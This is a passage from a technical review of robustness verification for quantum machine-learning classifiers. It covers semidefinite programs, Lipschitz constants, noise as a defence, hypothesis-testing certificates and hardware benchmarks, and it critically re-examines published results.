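The quick test can be loose for noisy circuits, so the SDP is useful there. Guan and colleagues estimate that an interior-point method takes on the order of d^6.5 operations for dimension d = 2ⁿ, and Guan and Ying still give that figure in 2026. They call verification efficient because this number is polynomial in d, but each additional qubit multiplies it by about 90. The table assumes 10¹² operations per second and ignores constant factors. Its last column is for a faster method explained below.

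| Qubits | d | Operations, d^6.5 | Time | Time for d³ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 75 minutes | 17 microseconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 14 months | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.4 × 10³⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years | 13 days |

Most of this cost comes from treating the problem as a general SDP. A short calculation, which is not from Guan and colleagues, reduces it to one unknown number. It uses Alberti's theorem, which Watrous recovers from the dual of the fidelity program. In the squared convention, the theorem implies

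F(ρ, σ) ≤ tr(ρY) tr(σY⁻¹)

for every positive definite Y. Choose Y⁻¹ = I + λA, with λ ≥ 0 small enough to keep the matrix positive definite. Any σ that prefers label k satisfies tr(Aσ) ≤ 0, so tr(σY⁻¹) is at most 1 and

F(ρ, σ) ≤ tr(ρ(I + λA)⁻¹) = Σᵢ wᵢ/(1 + λaᵢ).

Here aᵢ are the eigenvalues of A, and wᵢ is the probability of finding ρ in the matching eigenvector. By semidefinite duality, the λ that minimizes the sum gives the largest fidelity exactly, provided that class k is more likely than ρ's class for some state. In the one-qubit example, the sum is 0.75/(1 + λ) + 0.25/(1 − λ). Its minimum is 0.933, at λ = 0.268, so the radius is again 0.067.

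The sum is convex in λ, so a simple line search finds the minimum. Most of the computation is the eigendecomposition of A, which takes order d³ time, but one decomposition per pair of labels is enough for the whole dataset. Any admissible λ also gives a valid lower bound on the radius, so stopping the search early sacrifices completeness but not soundness. The dimension d still grows exponentially with the number of qubits, and storing A in full at 20 qubits takes about 18 terabytes, but this growth becomes a problem at much larger sizes than d^6.5 suggests.

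General solvers have also become faster. *QICS* (He, Saunderson and Fawzi, 2024) describes an interior-point solver for quantum information problems that accepts complex matrices directly. Most SDP software accepts only real matrices, so users have to double the matrix size. QICS performs about as well on SDPs as the best existing solvers.

Graphics processors help further. *CuClarabel* (2024) reports speedups of several times over CPU solvers, including on SDPs. *GPU-accelerated semidefinite programming for causal games* (2026) reports roughly a twentyfold speedup on its largest problems, though the GPU was slower on the smallest ones. Because solving time grows as d^6.5, a twentyfold speedup is not enough to handle one more qubit in the same time.

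The largest gains come from methods that search for low-rank solutions and store only a thin factor of the matrix. *cuHALLaR* (2025) solved matrix-completion problems with over 8 million rows and columns, about the size of a 23-qubit density matrix, in 142 seconds. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes another solver, cuLoRADS, that handled certain problems with 170 million rows within minutes. Neither result concerns quantum classifiers. A pure input always has a nearest adversarial state of rank one, which suits low-rank methods, but a noisy circuit generally produces a dense matrix A without the structure these methods exploit.

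Researchers have also proposed solving SDPs on quantum computers. *Bose-Einstein thermal operators for semidefinite optimization* (2026) gives the exponential dimension of quantum problems as a reason to do so, but the speedups it cites are polynomial. According to *Quantum Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Semidefinite Programming* (2025), a quantum solver has no asymptotic advantage on dense problems in the worst case.

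### Adversaries restricted to pure states

A verifier may want to consider only pure adversarial states, for example because an attacker alters an image before a noise-free encoding. For a pure input |ψ⟩, the problem becomes

minimise 1 − |⟨φ|ψ⟩|²
subject to ⟨φ|φ⟩ = 1, ⟨φ|A|φ⟩ ≤ 0.

The objective and both constraints are quadratic in |φ⟩, and the set of pure states is not convex. Guan and colleagues classify the problem as a quadratically constrained quadratic program, which is NP-hard in general, and conclude that verification becomes much harder. They leave open in their appendix whether this form has a polynomial-time algorithm. Guan and Ying use the same classification in 2026.

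This form does have one. The Toeplitz–Hausdorff theorem, a classical result about Hermitian matrices, implies that for any density matrix σ and any two Hermitian matrices A and B there is a pure state |φ⟩ with

⟨φ|A|φ⟩ = tr(Aσ) and ⟨φ|B|φ⟩ = tr(Bσ).

Set B = |ψ⟩⟨ψ|. Then tr(Bσ) is the fidelity of σ to the input, so some pure state is exactly as close to the input as the best mixed adversary and exactly as far across the boundary. The pure-state and mixed-state radii are therefore equal, and the SDP or the one-variable formula computes both. The pure-state problem is not convex, but this does not change the radius because the problem has only one inequality besides normalisation.

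Adding constraints can make the problem hard again. If |φ⟩ must have real, nonnegative amplitudes so that it decodes to an image, the problem includes testing whether a quadratic form is positive on all nonnegative vectors, which is NP-hard.

The choice of algorithm affects soundness as well as speed. For their digit classifier, Guan and colleagues used a general nonlinear solver from the SciPy library. Such a solver can stop at a local minimum and overestimate the radius, so the verifier may certify an input that is not robust.

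### Case studies

Guan and colleagues tested four noise-free classifiers: the one-qubit example, the six-spin phase classifier, one trained to detect whether a qubit in a six-qubit entangled state had been rotated by more than 90 degrees, and one trained to distinguish the digits 3 and 6. Lin and colleagues later ran VeriQR on similar models, with and without noise. The table gives selected results. Accuracy is the share of states certified at the stated infidelity ε, and "exact" refers to the combined algorithm.

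| Model | Qubits | ε | Noise | Quick test | Exact | Quick time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guan and colleagues* | | | | | | | |
| One-qubit regions | 1 | 0.001 | none | 88.13% | 90.00% | 0.005 s | 1.3 s |
| Phase of matter | 6 | 0.0004 | none | 98.30% | 98.40% | 1.5 s | 34 s |
| Rotated qubit | 6 | 0.0004 | none | 97.86% | 100% | 1.3 s | 365 s |
| Digits 3 and 6 | 8 | 0.0004 | none | 99.20% | 99.30% | 0.08 s | 0.9 s |
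| *Lin and colleagues* | | | | | | | |
| One-qubit regions | 1 | 0.001 | random + depolarising 0.005 | 87.62% | 90% | 0.005 s | 2.7 s |
| Spin chain | 4 | 0.005 | none | 86.41% | 100% | 0.004 s | 6.5 s |
| Clothing images | 8 | 0.001 | none | 90.60% | 97.40% | 0.04 s | 25 s |
| Clothing images | 8 | 0.001 | random + bit flip 0.05 | 87.60% | 96.70% | 14 s | 49 s |
| Digits 1 and 3 | 8 | 0.003 | none | 93.80% | 96.00% | 0.05 s | 18.5 s |

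The quick test certifies most of the states in a small fraction of the time the exact method takes. For the digits 1 and 3, it certifies 93.8% in 0.05 seconds, while the exact method certifies 96.0% in 18.5 seconds. Noise narrows the difference in speed. On clothing images, it raises the quick test's time from 0.04 to 14 seconds, presumably because the program then has to simulate density matrices instead of vectors.

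The 8-qubit times do not show how long the SDP takes. According to Veri-Q, the project that publishes VeriQR's code, both image datasets consist of pure states, for which the tool has a separate quadratic solver. The quick test left 94 clothing images undecided, which works out to about a quarter of a second each for the exact method. In the earlier experiments, the SDP took roughly 20 seconds per undecided state on the six-qubit rotation task. Lin and colleagues put the limit at 8 qubits when their approximate and tensor-network methods are not used.

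The accuracies in the noise-free rows are harder to accept. All four of the earlier classifiers end in a projective measurement, so the quick test should be exact and the two columns should match. For the one-qubit model, the quick test flagged 95 of 800 states as possibly non-robust and the SDP confirmed only 80, but the construction of |φ⟩ gives an adversarial state for each of the other 15. Numerical error is a likely cause. The number of flagged states grows by 98 between ε = 0.001 and 0.002, so computed radii that are too large by about 0.00015 would explain the difference. On the six-qubit rotation task, where the thresholds are as low as 0.0001, errors of a few ten-thousandths could make the SDP miss every adversarial example.

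Numerical error of that size can't explain all of VeriQR's results. For the 4-qubit spin chain at ε = 0.1, Veri-Q reports that the quick test certifies 12.8% of the states and the exact method 100%. If this noise-free model also ends in a projective measurement, all 558 flagged states have adversarial examples within 0.1 that the exact solver missed. Building |φ⟩ for a single flagged state and classifying it would show whether the solver is wrong. Until someone does this, the quick test's figures are safer for the noise-free models, including 93.8% for the digits.

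For noisy circuits, a gap between the columns can be real. Adding depolarising noise of level 0.005 to the one-qubit model lowers the quick test's figure from 88.12% to 87.62% but leaves the exact figure at 90%. The worked example shows the same pattern.

VeriQR also adds each adversarial example to the training data with its correct label and retrains the classifier. For the noise-free clothing model at ε = 0.005, Veri-Q reports that the number of non-robust states fell after retraining from 44 to 27 by the exact method and from 187 to 56 by the quick test. At ε = 0.001, the quick test's count fell only from 94 to 90. Judging by the percentages, the second check at ε = 0.005 covered 1,044 states, the original 1,000 plus the 44 adversarial examples. The improvement was therefore measured on data the classifier had trained on and may be smaller on new images.

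## Global robustness computed from eigenvalues

Global robustness compares every pair of nearby states, so there is no given input to start from, as there is in the semidefinite program for local robustness. In their fairness paper, Guan and colleagues reduce the problem to computing one number, K*, from the eigenvalues of a few matrices.

### The largest change in the output

Let d(ρ, σ) be the total variation distance between the output distributions for two inputs ρ and σ. K* is the smallest number K for which

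d(ρ, σ) ≤ K · T(ρ, σ)

holds for every pair of states, where T is the trace distance. Mathematicians call such a number a Lipschitz constant. Here it is at most 1, because no channel or measurement increases trace distance.

As in the semidefinite program, the verifier first pulls the measurement back through the circuit, so that outcome c has probability tr(W_c ρ) with W_c = ℰ†(M_c). Let S be the set of outcomes that are more likely for ρ than for σ, and let W_S be the sum of their matrices. The probabilities add up to 1 for both inputs, so what the outcomes in S gain, the others lose, and

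d(ρ, σ) = tr(W_S(ρ − σ)).

The difference ρ − σ splits into a positive part P and a negative part Q, so that ρ − σ = P − Q. Both parts are positive semidefinite and have trace T(ρ, σ). The term tr(W_S P) is therefore at most the largest eigenvalue of W_S times T(ρ, σ), and tr(W_S Q) is at least the smallest eigenvalue times T(ρ, σ). Subtracting gives

d(ρ, σ) ≤ [λ_max(W_S) − λ_min(W_S)] · T(ρ, σ).

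The eigenvectors for the two extreme eigenvalues attain this bound, so

K* = max over S of [λ_max(W_S) − λ_min(W_S)].

A set of outcomes and its complement give the same gap because their matrices add up to the identity. Two labels therefore require one matrix, and ten require 511.

A model is (ε, δ)-globally robust exactly when δ ≥ K*ε. At one point Lin and colleagues omit K* and write the condition as δ ≥ ε, which is sufficient but not necessary; they state it correctly later. The omission would not have changed any of the 36 verdicts in their main results table. Every model they declare robust has δ ≥ ε, and every model they reject has δ ≤ 0.75ε, which is less than K*ε because the computed K* is never below 0.83.

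For example, when one qubit is measured along z without noise, W₀ is |0⟩⟨0|, with eigenvalues 1 and 0, so K* = 1. Depolarising noise of strength 0.5 changes W₀ to ½|0⟩⟨0| + ¼I, with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, so K* = 0.5. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.06, the noisy model meets the robustness bound, but the noise-free model does not.

### Infinitely many violations from two eigenvectors

When a model fails, the same calculation produces counterexamples. Let |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩ be the eigenvectors for the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the best W_S. For any state ω, the two mixtures

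ε|ψ⟩⟨ψ| + (1 − ε)ω and ε|φ⟩⟨φ| + (1 − ε)ω

are at trace distance exactly ε, and their output distributions differ by exactly K*ε, which exceeds δ. Guan and colleagues call the pair (|ψ⟩, |φ⟩) a bias kernel. Since ω is arbitrary, one kernel yields infinitely many violating pairs. For the noise-free qubit with ε = 0.1 and ω at the centre of the Bloch ball, the two inputs have z = 0.1 and z = −0.1. They give outcome 0 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45.

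Restricting the inputs to pure states does not help the model. The superpositions

√((1+ε)/2)|ψ⟩ ± √((1−ε)/2)|φ⟩

do not violate the bound, because they differ only in a phase between the eigenvectors. Swapping the two coefficients instead gives two pure states at distance ε whose outputs again differ by K*ε.

However, a bias kernel may not correspond to people in the data. The loan and income models encode each applicant as a product state of separately rotated qubits, but the eigenvectors can be entangled states, which encode no applicant.

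### Tensor networks

Guan and colleagues put the worst-case running time at order N⁵ for a fixed number of labels, where N = 2ⁿ, so each extra qubit multiplies it by 32. Memory runs out first. At 27 qubits, W_S has 2⁵⁴ entries and would need about 288 petabytes, while their server had 2 terabytes of memory.

They avoid writing the matrix out by using a tensor network, which stores one small array for each gate or noise step. Two arrays share an index where a qubit passes from one to the other, and summing over the shared indices combines the arrays. The network for W_S contains the circuit once forwards and once in reverse, with the measurement between the two copies and the noise linking them. A program can multiply this network by a vector without building the matrix. At 27 qubits, the vector takes about 2 gigabytes of memory.

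The power method finds an extreme eigenvalue by repeated multiplication. It starts with an arbitrary vector, multiplies it by W_S, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The component along the top eigenvector grows fastest and eventually dominates. Applying the same procedure to I − W_S finds the bottom eigenvector.

Guan and colleagues used this method to compute K* for noisy 27-qubit models, which took between 4 minutes and 6 hours. At 29 qubits, all 24 runs with noise probabilities of 0.0001 or 0.001 finished within 80 minutes, but 8 of the 12 runs at 0.01 hit the 10-hour limit.

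These circuits were untrained, with random parameters, one convolution layer, one pooling layer and one measured qubit. If the convolution gates act in two rounds on neighbouring pairs, as in the tutorial circuit that Guan and colleagues extended, the measured qubit depends on at most eight qubits, including itself. The pooling gate connects it to one other qubit, and each of those two traces back to at most four. W_S is then a 256 × 256 matrix padded with identities, and an ordinary eigenvalue routine could handle it for a register of any size. The 27-qubit result is therefore little evidence of how the method would handle a deep circuit.

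Lin and colleagues tested a wider range of circuits, with a limit of 7,200 seconds per run. Their baseline computes K* without tensor networks.

| Qubits | Baseline | Tensor network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2–0.3 s | 6–28 s |
| 9 | 0.7–1.2 s | 6–41 s |
| 10 | 3–6 s | 16–82 s |
| 12 | 164–253 s | 65–676 s |
| 16 | timed out | 34–1,053 s |
| 20 | timed out | 70–4,636 s |

The tensor method is slower up to 10 qubits, faster in three of four runs at 12, and the only one to finish at 16 and 20.

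The tensor method also loses some accuracy. In the 28 runs that both methods completed, its K* is below the baseline's 27 times and equal to it once. The power method approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping early would produce this pattern. This error is unsafe because a K* that is too small makes a model look more robust than it is. In the worst case, an income model with phase-flip noise, the baseline gives 0.885 and the tensor method 0.860. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.087, the tensor method would wrongly certify that model as robust. The thresholds Lin and colleagues chose were never this close to the robustness boundary, but a sound verifier would need an upper bound on the error.

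### Why K* says little about a noise-free model

For a circuit without noise that ends in a projective measurement with at least two possible outcomes, K* is 1 regardless of training. Each W_S is then a projection rotated by a unitary matrix, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. In Guan and colleagues' tables, K* is 1.0000 for both trained finance models and for every random circuit without noise. The bound is exact, but computing it does not require a verifier.

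With noise, K* varies, but it may still reflect the noise more than the model. If a circuit measures one qubit along z and the only noise acts on that qubit just before the measurement, then K* in Lin and colleagues' convention is 1 − 4p/3 for depolarising noise, 1 − 2p for a bit flip and 1 for a phase flip. These formulas do not depend on the rest of the circuit, yet they match, to within 0.00001, eight of the nine baseline values for the hydrogen-chain models with a single type of added noise. The ninth is 0.854 instead of 0.850.

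A small K* is not always desirable either. Depolarising noise of strength 1 replaces every input with the same mixture, so K* is 0 and the model satisfies every fairness requirement because its output no longer depends on the applicant. Guan and colleagues prove that adding any kind of noise to a noise-free circuit never raises K*. They describe this as noise improving fairness, and Lin and colleagues as noise improving global robustness. Both descriptions are correct for output distributions, but the labels do not necessarily become harder to change.

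### Does noise protect a classifier?

The best-known positive answer comes from Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*. They add depolarising noise of total strength p to the whole register. With K equally sized outcomes, this changes the probability y of a label to

p/K + (1 − p)y.

All labels move towards 1/K by the same factor. Du and colleagues prove as a lemma that no label changes for any p below 1, so the robustness radius stays the same, as in the one-qubit example for local robustness.

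What grows with the noise is a lower bound on that radius. The proof uses differential privacy, a limit on the ratio by which any outcome's probability can change between nearby inputs. Noise helps because it keeps every probability away from zero, where ratios explode. For two labels and one measured qubit, with B the ratio of the larger noisy probability to the smaller, the bound certifies every state within trace distance

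(√B − 1) · p / (2(1 − p)).

At p = 0 this is zero, so the method can't certify anything without noise.

K* gives another bound: a label with probability ½ + m cannot change within trace distance m/K*. Depolarising noise multiplies both m and K* by 1 − p, so m/K* stays the same. The table shows both bounds for the state from that example, √0.75|0⟩ + √0.25|1⟩, measured along z. The state's exact robustness radius in trace distance is 0.25.

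| Noise p | Probability of the label | K* | Radius certified by K* | Radius certified by Du and colleagues | Runs needed, relative to p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.035 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.145 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.231 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.5025 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 10,000 |

As the noise increases, the privacy bound rises towards a radius that already held without the noise. The last column follows from Du and colleagues' result that the number of runs needed to determine the label grows as 1/(1 − p)².

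The same thing happens with one of their test flowers. Their bound certified the flower at distance 0.02 when p = 0.5 but not when p = 0.1, although the attack failed in both cases. The noise-free classifier gave the flower's label a probability of 0.589, so K* = 1 certifies a distance of 0.089 without noise.

The lemma also depends on each label covering the same number of measurement outcomes. Du and colleagues extend their results to a kernel classifier that assigns label 0 if all qubits are likely to read 0 and label 1 otherwise. With 8 qubits, only one of the 256 outcomes corresponds to label 0. If that outcome has probability 0.9, noise of strength 0.5 lowers it to 0.452 and changes the label to 1.

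Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, tested whether noise protects against attacks on seven classification tasks. They found no benefit with four or ten classes. On three of the binary tasks, noise helped against large perturbations, but typically only once accuracy was already near or below 50%. On a two-class version of the CIFAR image dataset, a noise level of 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 56% to 58% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.5% to 79%. At a noise level of 0.5, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack were both 49%.

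Their certified distances mostly fell as noise increased, from 0.024 at p = 0.1 to 0.0015 at p = 0.5 for two handwritten digits. Du and colleagues' formula predicts that the distances rise when a single noise channel acts on the whole register, so the simulated circuits probably lost more signal than the formula's p allows for. Clean accuracy also collapsed, which suggests that the noise changed labels. Whole-register depolarising noise cannot do this when the outcomes are equally sized.

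Noise on individual qubits can move the decision boundary because it shrinks a product of w Pauli matrices by a factor that depends on w, so different parts of the output shrink by different amounts. *Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation* (Filardo, 2026) gives this factor as (1 − 4γ/3)^(wL) for noise of strength γ after each of L layers. The formula assumes that w never changes, but a controlled-NOT gate can turn a one-qubit Pauli term into a two-qubit one.

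In the follow-up *Constructing Optimal Noise Channels for Enhanced Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2024) generalise the privacy bound to channels that shrink trace distances by a factor α and keep every outcome's probability above γ. The certified distance becomes (√B − 1)γ/α. It is infinite at α = 0, where the classifier guesses at random, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They also used semidefinite programming to find the best noise for circuits of up to 3 qubits. A little depolarising noise came close to that optimum on most datasets, and more noise usually made things worse. They optimised the noise on the same test samples they attacked, so the optimum is a benchmark and could not be deployed as a defence.

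Some of the evidence that noise protects these models measures sensitivity rather than label changes. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) reports robustness scores more than 64 times those of comparable classical networks and attributes the difference to noise weakening the gradients. The score depends on how strongly the output responds to the input, so, like K*, it can improve while the margin between the classes shrinks just as much.

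Training with noise, by contrast, can produce a different classifier. Filardo trained and tested some 4-qubit network-intrusion detectors without noise and others at γ = 0.3. Under a strong gradient attack, the noisy detectors averaged 79% accuracy over seven random starts, and the noise-free ones averaged 62%. Without an attack, accuracy was 92% for the noisy detectors and 94% for the noise-free ones. Two of the noise-free detectors fell below 50% under attack, but none of the noisy ones did.

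Filardo points out that weaker gradients cannot explain this result, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, and multiplying the gradient by a positive number does not change the signs. Filardo concludes that training with noise moved the decision boundary to a safer place. The experiment supports that explanation but does not isolate the effect of training, since the noisy detectors had noise in both training and testing. On a second dataset, accuracy under attack rose less, from 41% to 45%, and clean accuracy fell from 87% to 79%. A classical network trained on adversarial examples reached 71% under the same attack.

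## Guarantees from measurement outcomes alone

The semidefinite program and the constant K* both require the circuit's matrices, whose dimension grows exponentially with the number of qubits. The quick test uses only the outcome probabilities for the unperturbed input, which an experimenter can estimate by running the device many times. The number of runs needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the number of qubits, so the test avoids this exponential growth.

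A guarantee from measurement outcomes alone rests on two assumptions. The first is that the experimenter can prepare the same input repeatedly on a device that doesn't drift between runs. The second is that the perturbation affects only the input and has a known maximum size. That maximum must come from another source, because the outcomes show only how large a perturbation can be without changing the label.

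### The label as a hypothesis test

Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, derive a certificate from the limits on telling two states apart. Suppose the classifier gives ρ the label A with probability p_A, and a nearby state σ has another label. Answering "ρ" when the outcome is A and "σ" otherwise is then a test for distinguishing the two states. It recognises ρ with probability p_A and mistakes σ for ρ at most half the time.

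Quantum mechanics limits how good such a test can be. Let β(ρ, σ) be the smallest probability of mistaking σ for ρ that any measurement can achieve while recognising ρ with probability at least p_A. If

β(ρ, σ) > ½,

no measurement is good enough, including the classifier's own, so σ must also have label A.

For two pure states, β follows from plane geometry. Let γ be the angle between the two state vectors, so that F = cos²γ, and write p_A as cos²a. The best measurement projects onto a direction at angle a from ρ, on the side away from σ. That direction is at angle a + γ from σ, so β = cos²(a + γ). This exceeds ½ when a + γ is below 45 degrees, which gives the condition

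1 − F < ½ − √(p_A(1 − p_A)).

For outcome probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, a is 30 degrees, so γ can be any angle below 15 degrees. The certified infidelity is sin²(15°) = 0.067, the same as from the quick test. The two formulas agree for any two-label classifier because the two probabilities add up to 1, which makes ½(√p_A − √p_B)² equal to ½ − √(p_A p_B). The condition also holds for mixed states.

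Weber and colleagues prove that the condition is optimal when only p_A is known. If σ violates it, some classifier gives ρ label A with the same probability p_A but gives σ another label. A particular classifier may still be more robust than its certificate, as in the earlier example where depolarising noise lowered the certified infidelity to 0.016 while the true radius stayed at 0.067.

The optimality proof assumes that p_A and the upper limit p_B on every other label's probability add up to 1. When they add up to less, as they can with three or more labels, the certified infidelity is

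½(1 − √(p_A p_B) − √((1 − p_A)(1 − p_B))).

Weber and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis-testing bound is also optimal in this case. It isn't, because the quick test certifies robustness up to a larger infidelity whenever p_A + p_B is below 1. For probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the hypothesis-testing bound certifies up to 0.0105 and the quick test up to 0.0127.

For the running example, the earlier bound with K* = 1 certifies a trace distance of 0.25, which is exact. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) gives a different condition and calls it necessary and sufficient. For p_A = 0.75, Liu's formula allows a trace distance of 0.008, about a thirtieth of the exact value, so the condition cannot be necessary.

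### What a limited number of runs can certify

An experimenter never knows p_A exactly. Weber and colleagues therefore run the circuit N times and subtract a safety margin from the observed frequency of the most common label. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a frequency can stray from the true probability. With 95% confidence, the two differ by at most

√(ln 40 / (2N)).

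If the reduced frequency is still above ½, it replaces p_A in the formula. Otherwise the protocol gives no certificate.

Suppose that 750 of 1,000 runs give label A. The margin is 0.043, so p_A is at least 0.707 and the certified infidelity falls from 0.067 to 0.045. The table shows the result for other numbers of runs with the same observed frequency.

| Runs | Margin | Lower limit on p_A | Certified infidelity |
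|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.614 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.707 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.736 | 0.059 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.749 | 0.066 |
| no sampling error | 0 | 0.75 | 0.067 |

The original protocol uses a one-sided margin, which would give 0.047 for 1,000 runs. But the same runs also select the label, and near the decision boundary either label can win by chance, so the two-sided margin is safer. Hoeffding's inequality is also looser than necessary, and an exact binomial interval would certify about 0.052 from the same runs.

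Inputs near the decision boundary need many runs. The one-qubit classifier assigns the first central state its label with probability 0.544, so confirming the label alone takes about 970 runs. Certifying each of 100 inputs at 95% confidence allows about five wrong certificates on average. Requiring 95% confidence in all 100 at once lowers the certified infidelity in the example to 0.036.

The same calculation can start from a noisy input. If an experimenter knows that the infidelity between the prepared state and the intended one is at most 0.04, the 1,000 runs on the prepared state also certify the label of the intended state.

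Weber and colleagues also convert the certificate into limits on known kinds of noise. Phase damping, for instance, gradually destroys the superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. For the state √0.75|0⟩ + √0.25|1⟩, their formula guarantees the prediction up to a damping strength of 0.33. But if the classifier simply measures along z, even complete phase damping leaves both outcome probabilities unchanged. The certificate doesn't account for this because p_A doesn't specify which measurement the classifier makes.

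### Certificates on a trapped ion

In *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor*, Jin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) computed the hypothesis-testing bound from measurements on a barium ion. Their classifier distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they certified its labels for 88 of 100 test images. A certificate guarantees that a label is stable but not that it is correct, and the classifier mislabeled five of the certified images and three of the uncertified ones.

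This distinction answers one criticism of the bound. Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024), in *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, object that the bound in effect assumes perfect accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The bound's proof requires only that one label is more likely than the others, whether or not it is correct.

Their second, stronger objection is that in a large register, a perturbation can reduce the fidelity to zero without affecting anything the label depends on. For example, if the input is a basis state, flipping a qubit that the classifier ignores produces a state with infidelity 1. No certificate of this kind can cover that state, because the certified infidelity is never more than ½.

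### The benchmark on 20 superconducting qubits

*Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, which Guan and Ying review, reports the largest hardware test. The test used 20 qubits of a 72-qubit processor for two tasks.

The first task was to distinguish handwritten letters Q and T. The experimenters shrank each image to 15 × 15 pixels and encoded the central 169 pixels as rotation angles. The second used quantum data, namely 20-qubit cluster states, a standard kind of entangled state. The experimenters also rotated the qubits about the x axis and labelled a state "excited" if the angle exceeded 90 degrees. Both classifiers had 40 layers of gates and 181 trainable parameters, and took the label from a single output qubit. Test accuracy was 96% for the letters and 100% for the cluster states.

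For ten inputs per task, the experimenters compared the quick test's lower bound with an upper bound from an attack called Mask-FGSM. The attack estimates how strongly each input value influences the classifier's error, then shifts the most influential values in the direction that increases the error. For the letters, it changed about 15% of the pixels, which accounted for roughly 90% of the total influence. The experimenters increased the shift until the two labels were equally likely and recorded the infidelity at that point.

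| Task | Inputs | Average gap between upper and lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Letters Q and T | 10 | 0.00296 |
| Cluster states | 10 | 0.00325 |

The paper concludes that the lower bound is tight and the attack nearly optimal. But the infidelity it reports compares two states of the output qubit, which the experimenters reconstructed from measurements, not two 20-qubit inputs. The paper's supplement defines both states on the output qubit, although Guan and Ying describe the upper bound as a distance between input states.

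The difference matters because a circuit can reduce the infidelity between two states but cannot increase it. Two inputs may be much further apart than their output qubits, so the reported figure is not an upper bound on the robustness radius of the 20-qubit input. The lower bound remains valid for input states because its proof allows for this reduction. The small gap shows that the attack moved the output qubit almost directly towards the nearest undecided state.

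For the cluster states, the missing number is easy to calculate. The attack changed the rotation angles of eight neighbouring qubits. If each angle changes by δ, the infidelity between the ideal inputs is

1 − cos¹⁶(δ/2).

Changing each angle by π/8, enough to move those rotations from the edge of the "non-excited" training range to the class boundary, gives 0.27. Comparing this quantity with the lower bound at the point where the label changes would test how tight the bound is for the actual input. The letters have no separate input state to compare, because the same gates encode the pixels and apply the trained rotations.

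Sampling error could also be larger than the gap. The procedure Guan and Ying describe puts the measured probabilities into the formula without a confidence margin. For an input with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, reducing the effect of the Hoeffding margin to 0.003 would take nearly 70,000 runs.

The experimenters also corrected for qubit readout errors. On average, the processor identified |0⟩ correctly 95.8% of the time and |1⟩ 89.3% of the time. At these rates, a true probability of 0.75 for |1⟩ would appear as 0.68, and the certified infidelity would fall from 0.067 to 0.034. The correction reverses this drop, but the certificate then depends on a calibrated model of the detector.

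Retraining on adversarial examples raised the average lower bound for the least robust fifth of the inputs by a factor of 4.22 for the letters and 4.74 for the cluster states. Accuracy on unaltered letters fell to 88%, while accuracy on cluster states stayed at 100%.

The lower bound covers every input perturbation below its threshold, including untested kinds, while the attack tests one kind of perturbation on a few inputs. Neither can show that perturbations in practice will stay below the threshold.

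### Adding noise on purpose

Classical randomised smoothing gives an ordinary classifier outcome probabilities by running it on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added. It returns the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation s and this label has probability p_A, changing the input by less than s·Φ⁻¹(p_A) in Euclidean distance cannot alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p_A = 0.75, this distance is 0.67s.

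Weber and colleagues point out that quantum classifiers can have a certificate without added noise because their outcomes are already random. They also derive a bound for inputs with added depolarising noise, which they describe as an enhancement. For a fixed p_A, the certified distance does grow with the noise. But the noise also lowers p_A, so the running example gains nothing, as with the bound from K*.

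Their formula for pure one-qubit states certifies a trace distance of 0.259 both without noise and at noise strength 0.5, and 0.255 at strength 0.9.

With finite data, the tie disappears and noise weakens the guarantee. With 1,000 runs, the simpler trace-distance bound, which also covers mixed states, certifies a distance of 0.207 without noise and 0.164 at noise strength 0.5. Noise of that strength also lowers single-run accuracy from 90% to 70%, according to Liu's formula for two equally common labels.

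Other kinds of noise lead to other certificates. *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise* (2022) uses random rotations, and the survey *Adversarial Robustness in Distributed Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) includes random encodings of the input as another option.

Franco and colleagues argue that the noise must match the encoding for a certificate to be informative about the original data. For angle encoding, they recommend random rotations, which correspond to noisy features. For basis encoding, they recommend flipping a limited number of bits. Fidelity is useless here because changing even one bit produces an orthogonal state. For amplitude encoding, they recommend depolarising noise, arguing that it reduces the contrast between features. However, their derivation adds a density matrix to a state vector. The depolarised state is mixed,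 so it is not the encoding of any lower-contrast image.

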